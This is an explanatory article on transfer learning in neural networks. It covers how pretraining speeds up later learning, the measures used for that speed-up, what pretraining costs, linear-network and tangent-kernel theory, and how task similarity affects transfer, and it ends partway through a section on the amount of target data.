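# Transfer between related tasks in neural networks: why earlier training speeds up later learning

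## What does it mean for one task to speed up the learning of another?

Transfer learning means training a neural network on one problem and using the result as the starting point for another. For instance, a network that can already read handwritten digits usually learns to read handwritten letters in fewer passes through the data than one that starts from random settings. Engineers rely on this effect when they adapt an existing model instead of building a new one. But "speeds up" can mean several things, and whether earlier training speeds up later learning can depend on which measure is used.

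### Networks, weights and gradient steps

A neural network is a function containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Take a small one that reads digits. Its input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, which amounts to 784 brightness values. Next comes a hidden layer of 100 units. Each unit multiplies every pixel by a weight of its own, adds up the products together with one extra weight (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, for example one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer takes weighted sums of the 100 hidden values and produces ten scores, one per digit. The highest score is the network's answer. With x for the pixels and σ for the nonlinear function,

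h = σ(Wx + b)

scores = Vh + c

where W and b hold the hidden layer's weights, and V and c those of the last layer. Larger networks stack many hidden layers, but the arithmetic is of the same sort.

Training means adjusting the weights until the answers are good. The loss, L, is a single number for how wrong the scores are on a set of labelled examples. Its gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A gradient step moves each weight a little in the opposite direction:

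w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, and a full pass through the training set is called an epoch. The gradient describes the loss only near the current weights, so learning takes many small steps, and the number of steps depends partly on the starting weights.

### From digits to letters

A task is a distribution of inputs and a function from inputs to outputs that the network must learn. Reading digits is one task, and reading letters is another, with different images and 26 possible answers. If a network trains on digits and then on letters, reading digits is the source task and reading letters is the target task. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and collecting rewards, a task is an environment with a reward.

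The 100 hidden values are the network's features, the quantities it computes from the image on the way to an answer. After training on digits, one feature might respond to a vertical stroke and another to a closed loop. Letters have strokes and loops too, so the features may be worth keeping. The last layer, called the readout, turns features into answers. It has to be replaced because it has ten outputs and letters need 26. The usual method, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes, is to copy every weight except those in the readout, give the new readout random weights, and train the whole network on the target data, often with a smaller learning rate for the copied weights. In the small network above, 78,500 weights are copied and the new readout has 2,626 random weights.

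Training on digits first is called pretraining, and continuing to train on letters is called fine-tuning. The baseline is training from scratch, in which all 81,126 weights start at random and the network sees only letters. Li, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* that fine-tuning differs from training from scratch only in the starting weights. In joint training, one network learns digits and letters at the same time, with a readout for each, and the gradient steps for both tasks adjust the same hidden layer.

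Transfer is positive when a network does better on the target task, by some chosen measure, after earlier training than when trained from scratch, and negative when it does worse.

### Measures of transfer

Suppose we plot accuracy on letters against epochs of training on letters, with one curve for the fine-tuned network and one for the network trained from scratch. Reinforcement learning researchers developed terms for the ways two such curves can differ. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) describes five measures and the faults of each.

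The initial advantage, or "jumpstart", is the gap between the curves before any training on the target task, so it doesn't measure learning on that task. In the digits-to-letters case it is also close to zero, because both networks start with a random readout and guess correctly about once in 26 tries. It is more informative when the old readout still fits the new task, as when a game-playing program keeps the same set of moves.

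Time to threshold is the number of steps, examples or episodes a network needs to reach a stated level of performance. This measure is closest to the everyday sense of "faster", but the result depends on the level chosen. Two learning curves may be far apart at 80% accuracy and meet at 95%. Reporting a range of thresholds is less misleading, but it produces a curve instead of the single number people would like.

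Final performance is the level at which the learning curve flattens out. It can be hard to tell when that has happened, and two learners may reach the same level after very different amounts of data.

The area under the learning curve (total reward, in reinforcement learning) combines head start, speed and final level in one number. It depends heavily on the length of the run, because a slow learner with a slightly higher plateau will overtake a fast one if the run is long enough. Taylor and Stone's fifth measure, the transfer ratio, is the area with transfer minus the area without it, divided by the area without it. If the areas are 1,000 with transfer and 500 without, the ratio is 1. If both learners also receive a constant bonus worth 500 over the run, the ratio drops to 0.5, though neither has learned differently. Taylor and Stone recommend using several measures together.

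*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) measured how much pretraining can speed up later learning in real networks. The researchers took an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it on a range of smaller image datasets. They set the threshold at 90% of the best odds of a correct answer. If the best accuracy is 90%, for example, the odds are 9 to 1 and the threshold is about 89% accuracy. Averaged across datasets, fine-tuning reached the threshold in 26 epochs and training from scratch took 444, a 17-fold speed-up.

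### Who pays for the source task?

Those 26 epochs don't include the network's training on ImageNet. Whether they should depends on the purpose of the comparison. In a made-up example, a network trained from scratch on letters needs 100 epochs to reach 90% accuracy, while a network first trained for 30 epochs on digits needs 40 epochs of fine-tuning on letters to reach the same level. An epoch takes the same amount of compute on either task.

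Suppose a network takes 100 epochs to learn letters from scratch, but 40 after 30 epochs of pretraining on digits. If we count only the training on letters, pretraining saves 60 epochs, a speed-up of 100/40 = 2.5. If we also count the pretraining, the total is 70 epochs, so the saving falls to 30 epochs and the speed-up to about 1.4. Taylor and Stone call these measures "target task time" and "total time", and they observed that most of the transfer methods they surveyed ignored the source training. Ignoring it is reasonable for someone who downloads an existing model, but misleading if they train on digits only to help the network learn letters.

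Reuse changes the sum. If the same digit network serves as the starting point for several alphabets, each as hard as the first, the 30 epochs fall due only once:

| Target tasks (invented figures) | From scratch | Pretraining plus fine-tuning | Net saving | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 200 | 110 | 90 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 500 | 230 | 270 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 830 | 1,170 | 2.4 |

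The speed-up approaches 2.5 but never exceeds it. If pretraining takes P epochs, one run from scratch takes S and one fine-tuning run takes F, then pretraining breaks even after P/(S − F) targets. Here that is 30/60, or half a target, so pretraining already saves epochs overall with the first alphabet. If pretraining had taken 200 epochs, it would save epochs overall only from the fourth alphabet onward.

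*Transferable Fast Calorimeter Shower Generation via Multi-Geometry Pre-training* (2026) compares training times for networks that simulate showers of particles in detectors. Pretraining took 852 hours of graphics-processor time. Training from scratch for one detector took 304 hours, while fine-tuning the pretrained network took 125, so the time saved matches the pretraining time after about five detectors. A much smaller pretraining run took 45 hours and, with the same fine-tuning time, saved time overall on the first detector.

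The time spent on pretraining can cancel out the time it saves on the later task. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) covers a method that pretrains a network on the target task's own data. The standard schedule of 200 epochs of pretraining and 100 of fine-tuning takes three times as long as 100 epochs from scratch, but it improves accuracy. Ten epochs of pretraining gave a significant boost on two of the tasks tested, so much of the extra training time was avoidable.

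In other cases, a smaller saving remains after the earlier training is counted. The experiments in *μpscaling small models* (2026) start a large network from the weights of a small one trained on the same task. This is not transfer between tasks, but the speed-up similarly depends on whether the earlier training is counted. For one image network, the speed-up was 2-fold without counting the small network's training and 1.3-fold with it included. For a simpler network, the speed-ups were about 19-fold and 8.5-fold, respectively.

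### The scratch baseline

A speed-up is the amount of a resource that the baseline needs to reach a target, divided by the amount that the new method needs. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) uses this definition and notes that the resource may be training steps, examples, arithmetic operations or seconds, and that the baseline's settings may or may not have been tuned. When the baseline is a network trained from scratch, poor tuning therefore increases the measured speed-up, just as good pretraining does.

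The learning rate is the most important setting here. Training is slow if the rate is too small, and the loss fluctuates and may never settle if it is too large. A rate that suits fine-tuning may not suit training from random weights. Li and colleagues tried different learning rates and different values of momentum, which carries part of each step into the next and so makes steps effectively larger. The best combination for fine-tuning depended on how similar the source and target were. For an ImageNet network fine-tuned on photographs of dog breeds, many of which resemble its original training data, switching momentum off cut the error from 17.2% to 11.0%. On photographs of cars, the same change raised the error from 9.1% to 11.1%. Using the same settings for every run therefore favours some runs by accident.

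The best evidence of how much a poorly tuned baseline could distort a claim comes from a neighbouring field, the comparison of optimizers, which are the rules that turn gradients into steps. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that tuning the learning rate alone made a widely copied baseline up to twice as fast. Against properly tuned baselines, rival optimizers advertised as twice as fast were at most 1.4 times as fast. If tuning also halved the scratch run in the invented example, to 50 epochs, the speed-up on letters would shrink from 2.5 to 1.25, and the net saving of 30 epochs would become a loss of 20.

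The network trained from scratch also needs enough time to reach its best point. In *Scaling subjects in cross-modal alignment* (2026), which concerns networks that match recordings of brain activity to video, randomly initialised networks took a median of 125 epochs to reach their best point with data from 10 people and 775 epochs with data from 1,863. On the largest dataset, the pretrained network reached its best point by epoch 325, and stopping every network then would have cut the others off less than halfway to theirs. The pretrained network needed 26.6 quadrillion operations to reach its best point, while the same design trained from scratch needed 63.3 quadrillion. But a shallower design trained from scratch needed only 15.6 quadrillion and did better than the deeper scratch network on every test within its own task, so someone choosing what to build would also want to compare the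 pretrained network with the shallower one.

### Speed and final accuracy

Faster learning does not imply better final performance, even when the comparison is fair. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained networks to find and outline objects in photographs. Networks that started with weights pretrained on ImageNet improved faster early on, but those that started with random weights caught up when trained for more iterations and finished no worse. This held even with a tenth of the training data.

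In other comparisons, the network trained from scratch doesn't catch up. *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (2026) compares a small image network trained for 20 epochs from ImageNet weights with the same network trained for 100 epochs from random weights. On a dataset with 100 classes, the pretrained network reached 86.1% accuracy and the scratch network 76.0%, after about five times the training time. On two other datasets the gaps were 3.3 and 17.5 points. The largest gap was on Tiny ImageNet, a cut-down version of ImageNet, so the pretrained network had in effect already trained on the target task. The scratch network may also have improved with more than 100 epochs. Still, time to threshold can't measure the speedup for any accuracy above the scratch network's ceiling, because the scratch network never reaches it.

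The run with the lower loss partway through training may not have the lower loss at the end. Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross, sometimes more than once, as the learning rate fell towards the end of a run.

### Early history

Stevo Bozinovski and Ante Fulgosi published a paper on transfer in neural networks in 1976. It appeared in Croatian, in the proceedings of a symposium at Bled in Slovenia, and few people knew of it for decades. Bozinovski (2020), in *Reminder of the First Paper on Transfer Learning in Neural Networks, 1976*, sets out the mathematics. The network has a single trainable layer with one set of weights per class, and each time it misclassifies a pattern, the teacher adds that pattern to the weights of the correct class. Suppose pattern i belongs to class k and pattern j to class q. After pᵢ such corrections with pattern i and pⱼ with pattern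 j, the network classifies pattern i correctly if

aᵢᵢpᵢ − aᵢⱼpⱼ > (initial score of class q on pattern i) − (initial score of class k on pattern i)

where aᵢⱼ measures how far the two patterns overlap. The earlier task enters only on the right-hand side, as a lead for the wrong class or for the right one. A blank network has zero there. In experiments between 1976 and 1981, Bozinovski taught such networks letters on a grid of 7 by 5 points. A blank network needed 12 presentations to learn E, F and T, and one that already knew A, B and T needed 3. Negative transfer turned up as well: after E and F, learning A and B took 8 presentations instead of 2. With the full alphabet from one computer terminal as source and that from another as target, the number of trials fell from 395 to 178, though most of the letters were identical on the two machines.

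Interest revived in the 1990s, this time in networks with hidden layers. Pratt, Mostow and Kamm (1991), in *Direct Transfer of Learned Information Among Neural Networks*, moved weights from small speech-recognition networks into larger ones and reported speed-ups of up to an order of magnitude. In 1992 Pratt's *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks* addressed the problem that copying weights unchanged often left a network worse off than starting from random weights. Each hidden unit draws a boundary through the space of inputs. Where the copied weights are large, the unit's output y sits near 0 or 1. The gradient contains the factor y(1 − y), so it is then small, and the boundary hardly moves even if it is useless for the new task. Shrinking all the weights doesn't solve this, because the useful boundaries then drift away. Pratt's method scored each boundary by how well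 it separated the target classes, scaled its weights in proportion, gave low-scoring boundaries small or random weights, and randomised the readout. On a toy problem, training took 390 epochs with this method, compared with about 600 from random weights and 3,100 with weights copied unchanged. On seven larger tasks, including vowel recognition and heart-disease diagnosis, the method was faster than random initialisation on six and level on the seventh, with the same final accuracy. Choosing its two constants took several short trial runs for each pair of tasks, which offsets some of the time saved.

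In the standard definition of joint training, from Caruana's *Multitask Learning* (1997), a network learns several tasks in parallel through a shared representation, so that what it learns for one can help with the others. In his simplest version, every task has its own output on top of a common hidden layer. A simulated road-following network that also had to predict features such as the road's edges and centre made steering errors about 16% smaller than the best network trained on steering alone. Caruana named faster learning as another possible benefit of transfer but studied accuracy instead, so his results don't show whether joint training reduces the number of training steps.

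## Why does gradient descent learn the second function faster?

In Bozinovski's 1976 single-layer network, earlier training could speed up later learning only by giving the right class a lead in the scores. A network with a hidden layer can also learn quickly because that layer already computes something useful, even if a new readout leaves the right class with no initial lead. A network with just two weights can show both effects.

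### A network with two weights

The network takes one number, x. It multiplies x by a weight a to get its only feature, then multiplies the feature by a readout weight b, so its output is abx. There is no nonlinear function. The task is to output sx for some fixed number s, which the network does once the product u = ab equals s. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, the loss is ½(s − ab)². For small steps, gradient descent moves the weights according to

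τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where t counts steps and τ is 1/η. At a learning rate of 0.01, for example, τ is 100 steps.

Each equation multiplies the remaining error, s − ab, by the other layer's weight. A small increase in a raises the output by only b times that amount, so when b is tiny the gradient for a is tiny too, however wrong the output is. The same goes for b when a is tiny. With s = 1 and both weights at 0.01, the output is 0.0001 instead of 1, yet both gradients are only about 0.01. As either weight grows, the other grows faster, so u rises exponentially and doubles about every 0.35τ. But it starts so small that it needs ten doublings to reach a tenth of the target. The loss curve therefore shows a long plateau followed by a sudden drop.

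If a and b start equal they stay equal, and the two equations reduce to τ du/dt = 2u(s − u). Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this for the time that u takes to go from u₀ to u_f:

t = (τ/2s) ln[u_f(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u_f))]

The two-weight equations come from a full linear network with many inputs, hidden units and outputs. Such a network learns "modes", each of which pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs. The strength of the correlation between the two patterns is s. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the starting weights line up with the modes, then each mode has its own a and b, and the network learns it independently of the others. Learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong correlations first.

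### Three starting points

Let s = 1, and let the threshold be u = 0.9. A network trained from scratch, with a = b = 0.01, has u₀ = 0.0001. The formula gives

t = (τ/2) ln[(0.9 × 0.9999) / (0.0001 × 0.1)] = (τ/2) ln 89,991 ≈ 5.7τ

Of this, 3.5τ goes by before the network has learned the first tenth of the answer.

Suppose instead that earlier training has left the mode half learned, with u₀ = 0.5 and both weights at about 0.71. Then

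t = (τ/2) ln[(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.1)] = (τ/2) ln 9 ≈ 1.1τ

The remaining case resembles the move from digits to letters. Training on a source task of strength 1 leaves a = b = 1, and a new readout then replaces the old one, so fine-tuning starts at a = 1 and b = 0. The formula for equal weights no longer applies, but a conserved quantity does the job. Multiply the first equation by a and the second by b, and the right-hand sides are identical, so a² and b² grow at the same rate and a² − b² never changes. By the product rule, τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). Since (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4u², this becomes

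τ du/dt = √((a² − b²)² + 4u²) (s − u)

Here a² − b² = 1, and integrating from u = 0 to u = 0.9 gives about 1.5τ.

| Starting point | a | b | a² + b² | Error, s − u | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 1.0 | 5.7τ |
| Half-learned mode | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1τ |
| Learned feature, empty readout | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.5τ |

The half-learned mode gives a 5.2-fold speed-up and the learned feature a 3.8-fold one. Both figures depend on the size of the initial scratch weights. If these start at 0.1 instead of 0.01, the scratch time falls to 3.4τ and the speed-ups to 3.1 and 2.3. Random weights that are too small therefore exaggerate the benefit of pretraining, much as a badly chosen learning rate does. Source training also takes time, about 5.7τ to bring a and b close to 1. When that is included, the learned feature saves no time until the second target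 task.

### Part of the answer, or only the features

The output improves at a speed equal to the remaining error, s − u, times the factor a² + b², which measures how strongly the output responds to a step. The learned feature with an empty readout has no initial advantage in error, since its output is zero. But its factor is 1, compared with 0.0002 for the scratch network, so its output starts moving 5,000 times as fast. The half-learned mode has the large factor and only half the error.

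To see what half the answer is worth without the large factor, suppose we take a scratch network with both weights at 0.01 and add to its output a term, 0.5x, that training can't change. The two weights now have to learn only the other half, but the remaining strength is s = 0.5, so they climb off the plateau half as fast, and the network reaches 0.9 after 9.9τ. The plain scratch network, which starts without the added term, overtakes it after about 4.6τ. So in this model a partial answer shortens the time to 90% only if the weights that produce it can go on learning. The example also shows that a network can start ahead and still take longer to reach a threshold.

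A learned feature also helps more if it can keep changing. With *a* fixed at 1, training the readout alone takes τ ln 10, or about 2.3τ, to reach 90%. When both weights train, *a* grows to 1.24 and the time drops to 1.5τ. But if the source task left weights that give the wrong sign, then under the same equations a network starting from those weights learns more slowly than one starting fresh.

### More layers make the plateau longer

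The scratch network is at a greater disadvantage with more layers. In a chain of four weights, each weight's gradient contains the product of the other three. If all four start at 0.01, that product is one millionth, and the time to 90% rises from 5.7τ to about 5,000τ.

Saxe and colleagues tested how earlier training affects a five-layer linear network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the source task, each layer in turn learned to reproduce the output of the layer below. The target task was to name the digit. The pretrained network learned faster than one that started with small random weights, even counting the pretraining time. According to their theory, this should happen when the directions in which the images vary most are also the ones that the classification depends on, a condition that MNIST roughly meets.

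But deep linear networks learned MNIST just as fast without pretraining when Saxe and colleagues started them from random orthogonal matrices, which pass signals through without stretching or shrinking them in any direction. This held in networks of up to 100 layers. The orthogonal weights contained no information about digits, so pretraining's advantage over ordinary random weights in these networks came from the scale of the weights, which a better random start could match. In nonlinear networks, pretraining seems to help beyond setting the scale. In the studies that Saxe and colleagues reviewed, pretrained networks still converged faster than networks with carefully scaled random weights, even under second-order optimizers, which use the curvature of the loss to choose their steps. With enough training, both kinds of network could reach the same training loss.

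### The tangent kernel

The factor a² + b² has a counterpart in every network trained by gradient descent. Let f(x) be the output for input x, and let ∇f(x) be the list of its derivatives with respect to all the weights. On the squared loss, a step moves the weights by −η Σ ∇f(x)(f(x) − y), where the sum runs over the training examples and y is the correct output for x. To first order, the output for any input x′ then changes by

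Δf(x′) = −η Σ K(x′, x)(f(x) − y)

K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)

The function K, called the tangent kernel, measures how much a step taken to correct the error on x also moves the output for x′. If the kernel is large for two pictures of the letter A, correcting one corrects the other. If it is near zero, the network has to learn each picture separately. In the two-weight network, ∂f/∂a = bx and ∂f/∂b = ax, so K(x′, x) = (a² + b²)x′x. The factor in the table is the kernel for a unit input.

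Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, give the kernel of any two-layer linear network. With one output it has two parts:

K(x′, x) = h(x′) · h(x) + |v|² x′ · x

Here h(x) is the list of features for x and v is the list of readout weights. The first part of the kernel comes from training the readout and the second from training the hidden layer. When the readout is new and close to zero, the second part nearly vanishes, leaving the similarity between the two inputs' features. Good features therefore speed up learning even when the network can't yet answer anything, because inputs with similar answers already have similar features and each step corrects many errors together.

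If the kernel stays fixed, it determines the whole course of training. Make a table of K for every pair of training examples and find its eigenvectors, which are the patterns of error that a step shrinks without mixing them into one another. Zancato, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Training Time Without Training*, write the loss after time t as

L(t) = Σₖ e^(−2ηλₖt) (δy · vₖ)²

where δy is the list of initial errors, vₖ the kth eigenvector and λₖ its eigenvalue. A part of the error that lies along an eigenvector with a hundredth of the eigenvalue takes a hundred times as long to shrink. A network therefore learns a task quickly if the errors lie mostly along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

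### Lazy training and feature learning

Whether the kernel stays fixed depends on how far the weights must move. If the two-weight network starts at a = 10 and b = 0, b only has to rise to about 0.1 to reach u = 1. a barely changes, and the kernel goes from 100 to 100.02. This is lazy training, in which the network fits the task with the features it began with. If the network instead starts at a = b = 0.01, the kernel grows 10,000-fold, from 0.0002 to 2, which is called feature learning or the rich regime.

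Dominé and colleagues show that the learning curve is S-shaped, with a plateau, when the two layers start with weights of equal size. The curve approaches a plain exponential as the starting sizes become more unequal, because the larger layer then hardly changes. The two-weight equation also gives a nearly exponential curve when a² − b² is large, because the square root is then almost constant.

If training on the source task is lazy, it leaves the kernel unchanged, so errors on the target task shrink at the same rates as they would from scratch. The network's outputs may start closer to the new answers, but a new readout removes this advantage. Training on the source task can speed up later learning through the kernel only if it changes the features, which changes the kernel.

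This applies to the source task only. Fine-tuning can be lazy and still benefit, because earlier feature learning produced the kernel it holds fixed. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) separate these possibilities in diagonal linear networks, which are essentially many copies of the two-weight model side by side, one for each input. When the starting weights are very large compared with what the source task requires, fine-tuning is lazy and pretraining has no effect on the function it finds. With smaller starting weights, fine-tuning can be lazy and still depend on pretraining, or it can ignore pretraining and learn features afresh. Between these extremes, fine-tuning both reuses the old features and refines them, and small starting weights in the earlier layer encourage this. Anguita and colleagues studied the error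 on new data after training had finished, so they learned which function a network ends up with but not how quickly it gets there. They found that the same settings affected accuracy on new data in image networks and in small transformers (the design behind language models) trained on modular arithmetic.

### A spike in the kernel

How much does a source task change the kernel? Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, answer this exactly for a very wide linear network with one hidden layer. The input x is a list of D independent random numbers, and the source task is to compute β · x/√D, where β is a fixed direction. Before training, the similarity of two inputs' features is just x · x′, and every direction counts equally. After training on unlimited source data it is

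K(x, x′) = xᵀ[I + (χ/D)ββᵀ]x′

χ = √(1 + γ²) − 1

The added term is a spike that makes the kernel larger along β and leaves it unchanged in directions perpendicular to β. The number γ sets the strength of feature learning. The network divides its output by γ, so with a larger γ the weights must move further to produce the same output. As γ approaches zero, training becomes lazy and the spike disappears.

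The formula for χ can be derived much as in the two-weight model. Let A be the mean square of the hidden units' responses to an input along β, B the mean square of the readout weights, and u the mean product of the two. With random weights of unit variance, A = B = 1 and u = 0. Each step adds a small multiple of the readout weights to the responses and the same multiple of the responses to the readout weights, which leaves (A + B)² − 4u² unchanged. (For a single hidden unit, this is the square of a² − b².) Since A and B stay equal, A² − u² = 1 throughout. The output is u/γ, so training stops when u = γ, where A = √(1 + γ²). χ is the increase in A from its initial value of 1, which is √(1 + γ²) − 1.

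If we now freeze the features and train a new readout on a target task with plentiful data, the error along β shrinks 1 + χ times as fast as it would with untrained features. The rate is unchanged in all other directions. The speed-up is a factor of 1.4 for γ = 1, 3.2 for γ = 3 and 10 for γ = 10. If the target lies at an angle to β, the speed-up applies only to its component along β.

These figures assume that both networks use the same learning rate, and here that assumption matters. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate times the largest eigenvalue exceeds 2. The untrained kernel in this example is equally large in every direction, so a network trained from scratch could take steps 1 + χ times as large and keep up. Real data are rarely so even. If the direction that matters for the target has an eigenvalue of 0.01 while some irrelevant direction has an eigenvalue of 1,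 a larger learning rate can't help, because the irrelevant direction already limits it. Raising the useful eigenvalue to 0.5 would then make learning 50 times as fast at the same learning rate. (The three cases of the two-weight model don't have this problem, since their kernels end up at 2 or 2.2 and tolerate nearly the same learning rate.)

The spike also lowers the final error when target data are scarce, which a larger learning rate can't do. When the target is identical to the source and there are half as many examples as input dimensions, Lauditi and colleagues' formula gives a test error of 0.5 with untrained features and about 0.12 with γ = 3. With limited source data, however, the kernel also acquires spikes from chance patterns in the source examples, and these can cancel the gain.

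### What linear networks leave out

A linear network with many layers can't compute anything that a single linear layer couldn't. Its features are weighted sums of the inputs, so earlier training can amplify or shrink directions already in the inputs, but it can't build a detector for closed loops out of pixels. A linear network also has no equivalent of the saturated hidden units that Pratt had trouble with in 1992. Saxe and colleagues expect their solutions to describe some nonlinear networks early in training, while small weights keep those networks nearly linear, and to become less accurate later.

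The exact solutions also assume infinitely small steps. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) describes experiments with realistic step sizes. When networks started from the same weights, larger learning rates aligned the kernel's leading eigenvectors more closely with the training labels. The learning rate used on the source task may therefore affect how fast the network learns the next task, and none of the formulas above include this effect.

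### Evidence from nonlinear networks

The S-shaped curve still appears in at least one mildly nonlinear network. Saxe and colleagues trained a network with tanh, a smooth, saturating function, on 32 input patterns whose outputs followed a branching hierarchy. Its learning curves stayed reasonably close to the linear formula, and stronger modes rose earlier, but the researchers warned that the match probably depends on the task.

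Zancato and colleagues provide more direct evidence on transfer. They took image networks pretrained on ImageNet, computed the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights, and used it to predict how many steps fine-tuning would need to reach a given training loss. Each target task had five classes from one of several image collections, with up to 150 pictures per class. For full-batch gradient descent, the prediction was within 13% of the true number 95% of the time. For training on small random batches, it was within 20%. The predictions were worst on a dataset of surface textures, which differ from ImageNet's pictures of objects, presumably because the features had to change more. The tasks were small, the runs lasted only 150 steps, and the predictions covered only training loss. Still, the kernel at the pretrained weights contained most of the information needed to predict how fast the network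 would learn the next task.

*A linearized framework and a new benchmark for model selection for fine-tuning* (2021) gives a cruder estimate of how fast a pretrained network will learn: yᵀKy, which can be computed from the labels y and the table of kernel values K without simulating training. This number is large when examples with the same label have similar gradients. In the two-weight model, it equals (a² + b²)s², the initial rate of learning.

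In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) tested whether the change in the kernel causes the speed-up, which prediction alone doesn't show. They trained an image network on an artificial labelling of small photographs, chosen to be hard for its initial kernel. Then they trained two linear models on the same labels that differed only in their kernel: one used the network's initial kernel and the other its final kernel. The model with the final kernel fitted the training data much faster, so the changed kernel was responsible. The source and target were the same task here, which makes this the most favourable case for transfer.

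The faster model also did considerably worse on new pictures. Within a few passes through the data, the kernel had adapted to the training labels and to the peculiarities of those examples. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used labels based on what the photographs showed, the same adaptation improved test accuracy for some networks. So a changed kernel can speed up fitting while either raising or lowering accuracy on new data.

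Their measurements also suggest that the spike is not unique to linear networks. In a small image network, training raised the kernel's alignment with the function being learned far more than its alignment with other functions, whose relative standing hardly changed. The kernel also grew overall, which the linear result with frozen directions doesn't predict.

Lauditi and colleagues tested their wider theory of nonlinear networks on networks with 20,000 hidden units that replace negative values with zero. In one experiment, they pretrained networks to distinguish two classes of photographs using 10,000 examples, then trained them to distinguish two other classes using 200. Pretraining lowered the test error at every strength of feature learning they tried on the second task, and the theory predicted the curves well. Pretraining on a linear function also helped networks learn its square. But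 pretraining on a fifth-degree polynomial didn't help them learn a second-degree one, even though the two depended on similar directions in the input. Lauditi and colleagues attribute this to features that the harder function needed and the easier one didn't.

For language models, the open question is whether fine-tuning is lazy enough for a fixed kernel to describe it. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) gives a proof that the kernel stays stable during training from pretrained weights in sufficiently wide networks, including ones with transformer layers. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. This keeps fine-tuning close to its fixed-kernel approximation, though too strong a penalty can hurt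 performance. Without the penalty, fine-tuning is only sometimes close to lazy. Where the approximation held, the spread of the kernel's eigenvalues before training correlated strongly with the later performance of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters.

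## What makes two tasks close enough to help each other?

Training on a source task makes the kernel larger along the source's direction, so it speeds up a target task only to the extent that the target shares that direction. A single angle describes how much two linear tasks share. Let the input x have independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1. The source task is to compute βₛ · x and the target task is to compute βₜ · x, where βₛ and βₜ are unit vectors separated by an angle θ. The tasks are identical at 0° and unrelated at 90°. At 180°, the target is the source with every answer's sign reversed.

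### Similar answers and similar features

If the network keeps its old readout, it starts the target task with the source task's outputs, and its mean squared error is |βₛ − βₜ|² = 2(1 − cos θ). A network that outputs zero for every input, which is roughly where training from scratch begins, has an error of 1. Keeping the old readout therefore gives an initial advantage only if cos θ is above ½, so θ must be below 60°. The initial error is 2 at 90° and 4 at 180°.

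Now suppose the network keeps its features but gets a new readout, with every weight at zero. Let the kernel's spike have size χ = 2, so that error along βₛ shrinks three times as fast as error in any other direction, and freeze the features so that the kernel stays fixed. The target has a component cos θ along the source direction and a component sin θ across it. With unlimited data, the error after time t (in units of τ) is

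cos²θ · e^(−6t) + sin²θ · e^(−2t)

With untrained features and the same learning rate, it is e^(−2t). The feature overlap of the two tasks, cos²θ, is the share of the target function that the features learned on the source task can express.

If cos²θ is 0.81, an angle of about 26°, the error falls to 0.1 after 0.53τ, compared with 1.15τ for untrained features. It falls to 0.01 after 1.48τ, compared with 2.30τ. The speed-up drops from 2.2 to 1.6 because the network soon learns the part of the target along βₛ, then learns the rest at the ordinary rate. The time saved never exceeds 0.83τ, however low the error threshold. If cos²θ is only 0.1, earlier training saves almost no time.

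| Angle θ | Starting error with old readout | Feature overlap, cos²θ | Time to error 0.1 with new readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 0.38τ |
| 26° | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.53τ |
| 60° | 1 | 0.25 | 1.01τ |
| 72° | 1.4 | 0.10 | 1.10τ |
| 90° | 2 | 0 | 1.15τ |
| 180° | 4 | 1 | 0.38τ |
| Untrained features | 1 | – | 1.15τ |

The reversed task, at 180°, has the best possible features, although its starting error is the largest possible. Even if the network keeps its old readout, its error is 4e^(−6t), which reaches 0.1 after 0.61τ, much sooner than in the network with untrained features. This advantage depends on freezing the features. In the two-weight network, where both layers train, starting with the wrong sign slowed learning.

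Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, found the same split between features and output in a small classifier. They trained it on one yes-or-no task and reused it for another, controlling the correlation between the input features that mattered for each task. When the correlation was negative, the old output did worse than guessing on the second task, but the same features helped once they retrained the single readout weight.

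### The amount of target data

With limited target data, whether two tasks are close enough also depends on how many examples there are. Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025), in *Features are fate*, calculated the final error for deep linear networks in the extreme case of feature learning, where training on the source task leaves βₛ as the network's only feature. The target task has n noisy examples with d input dimensions, and the noise has variance σ². If the features stay frozen and only the readout trains, the expected error is

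sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ)/(n − 2)

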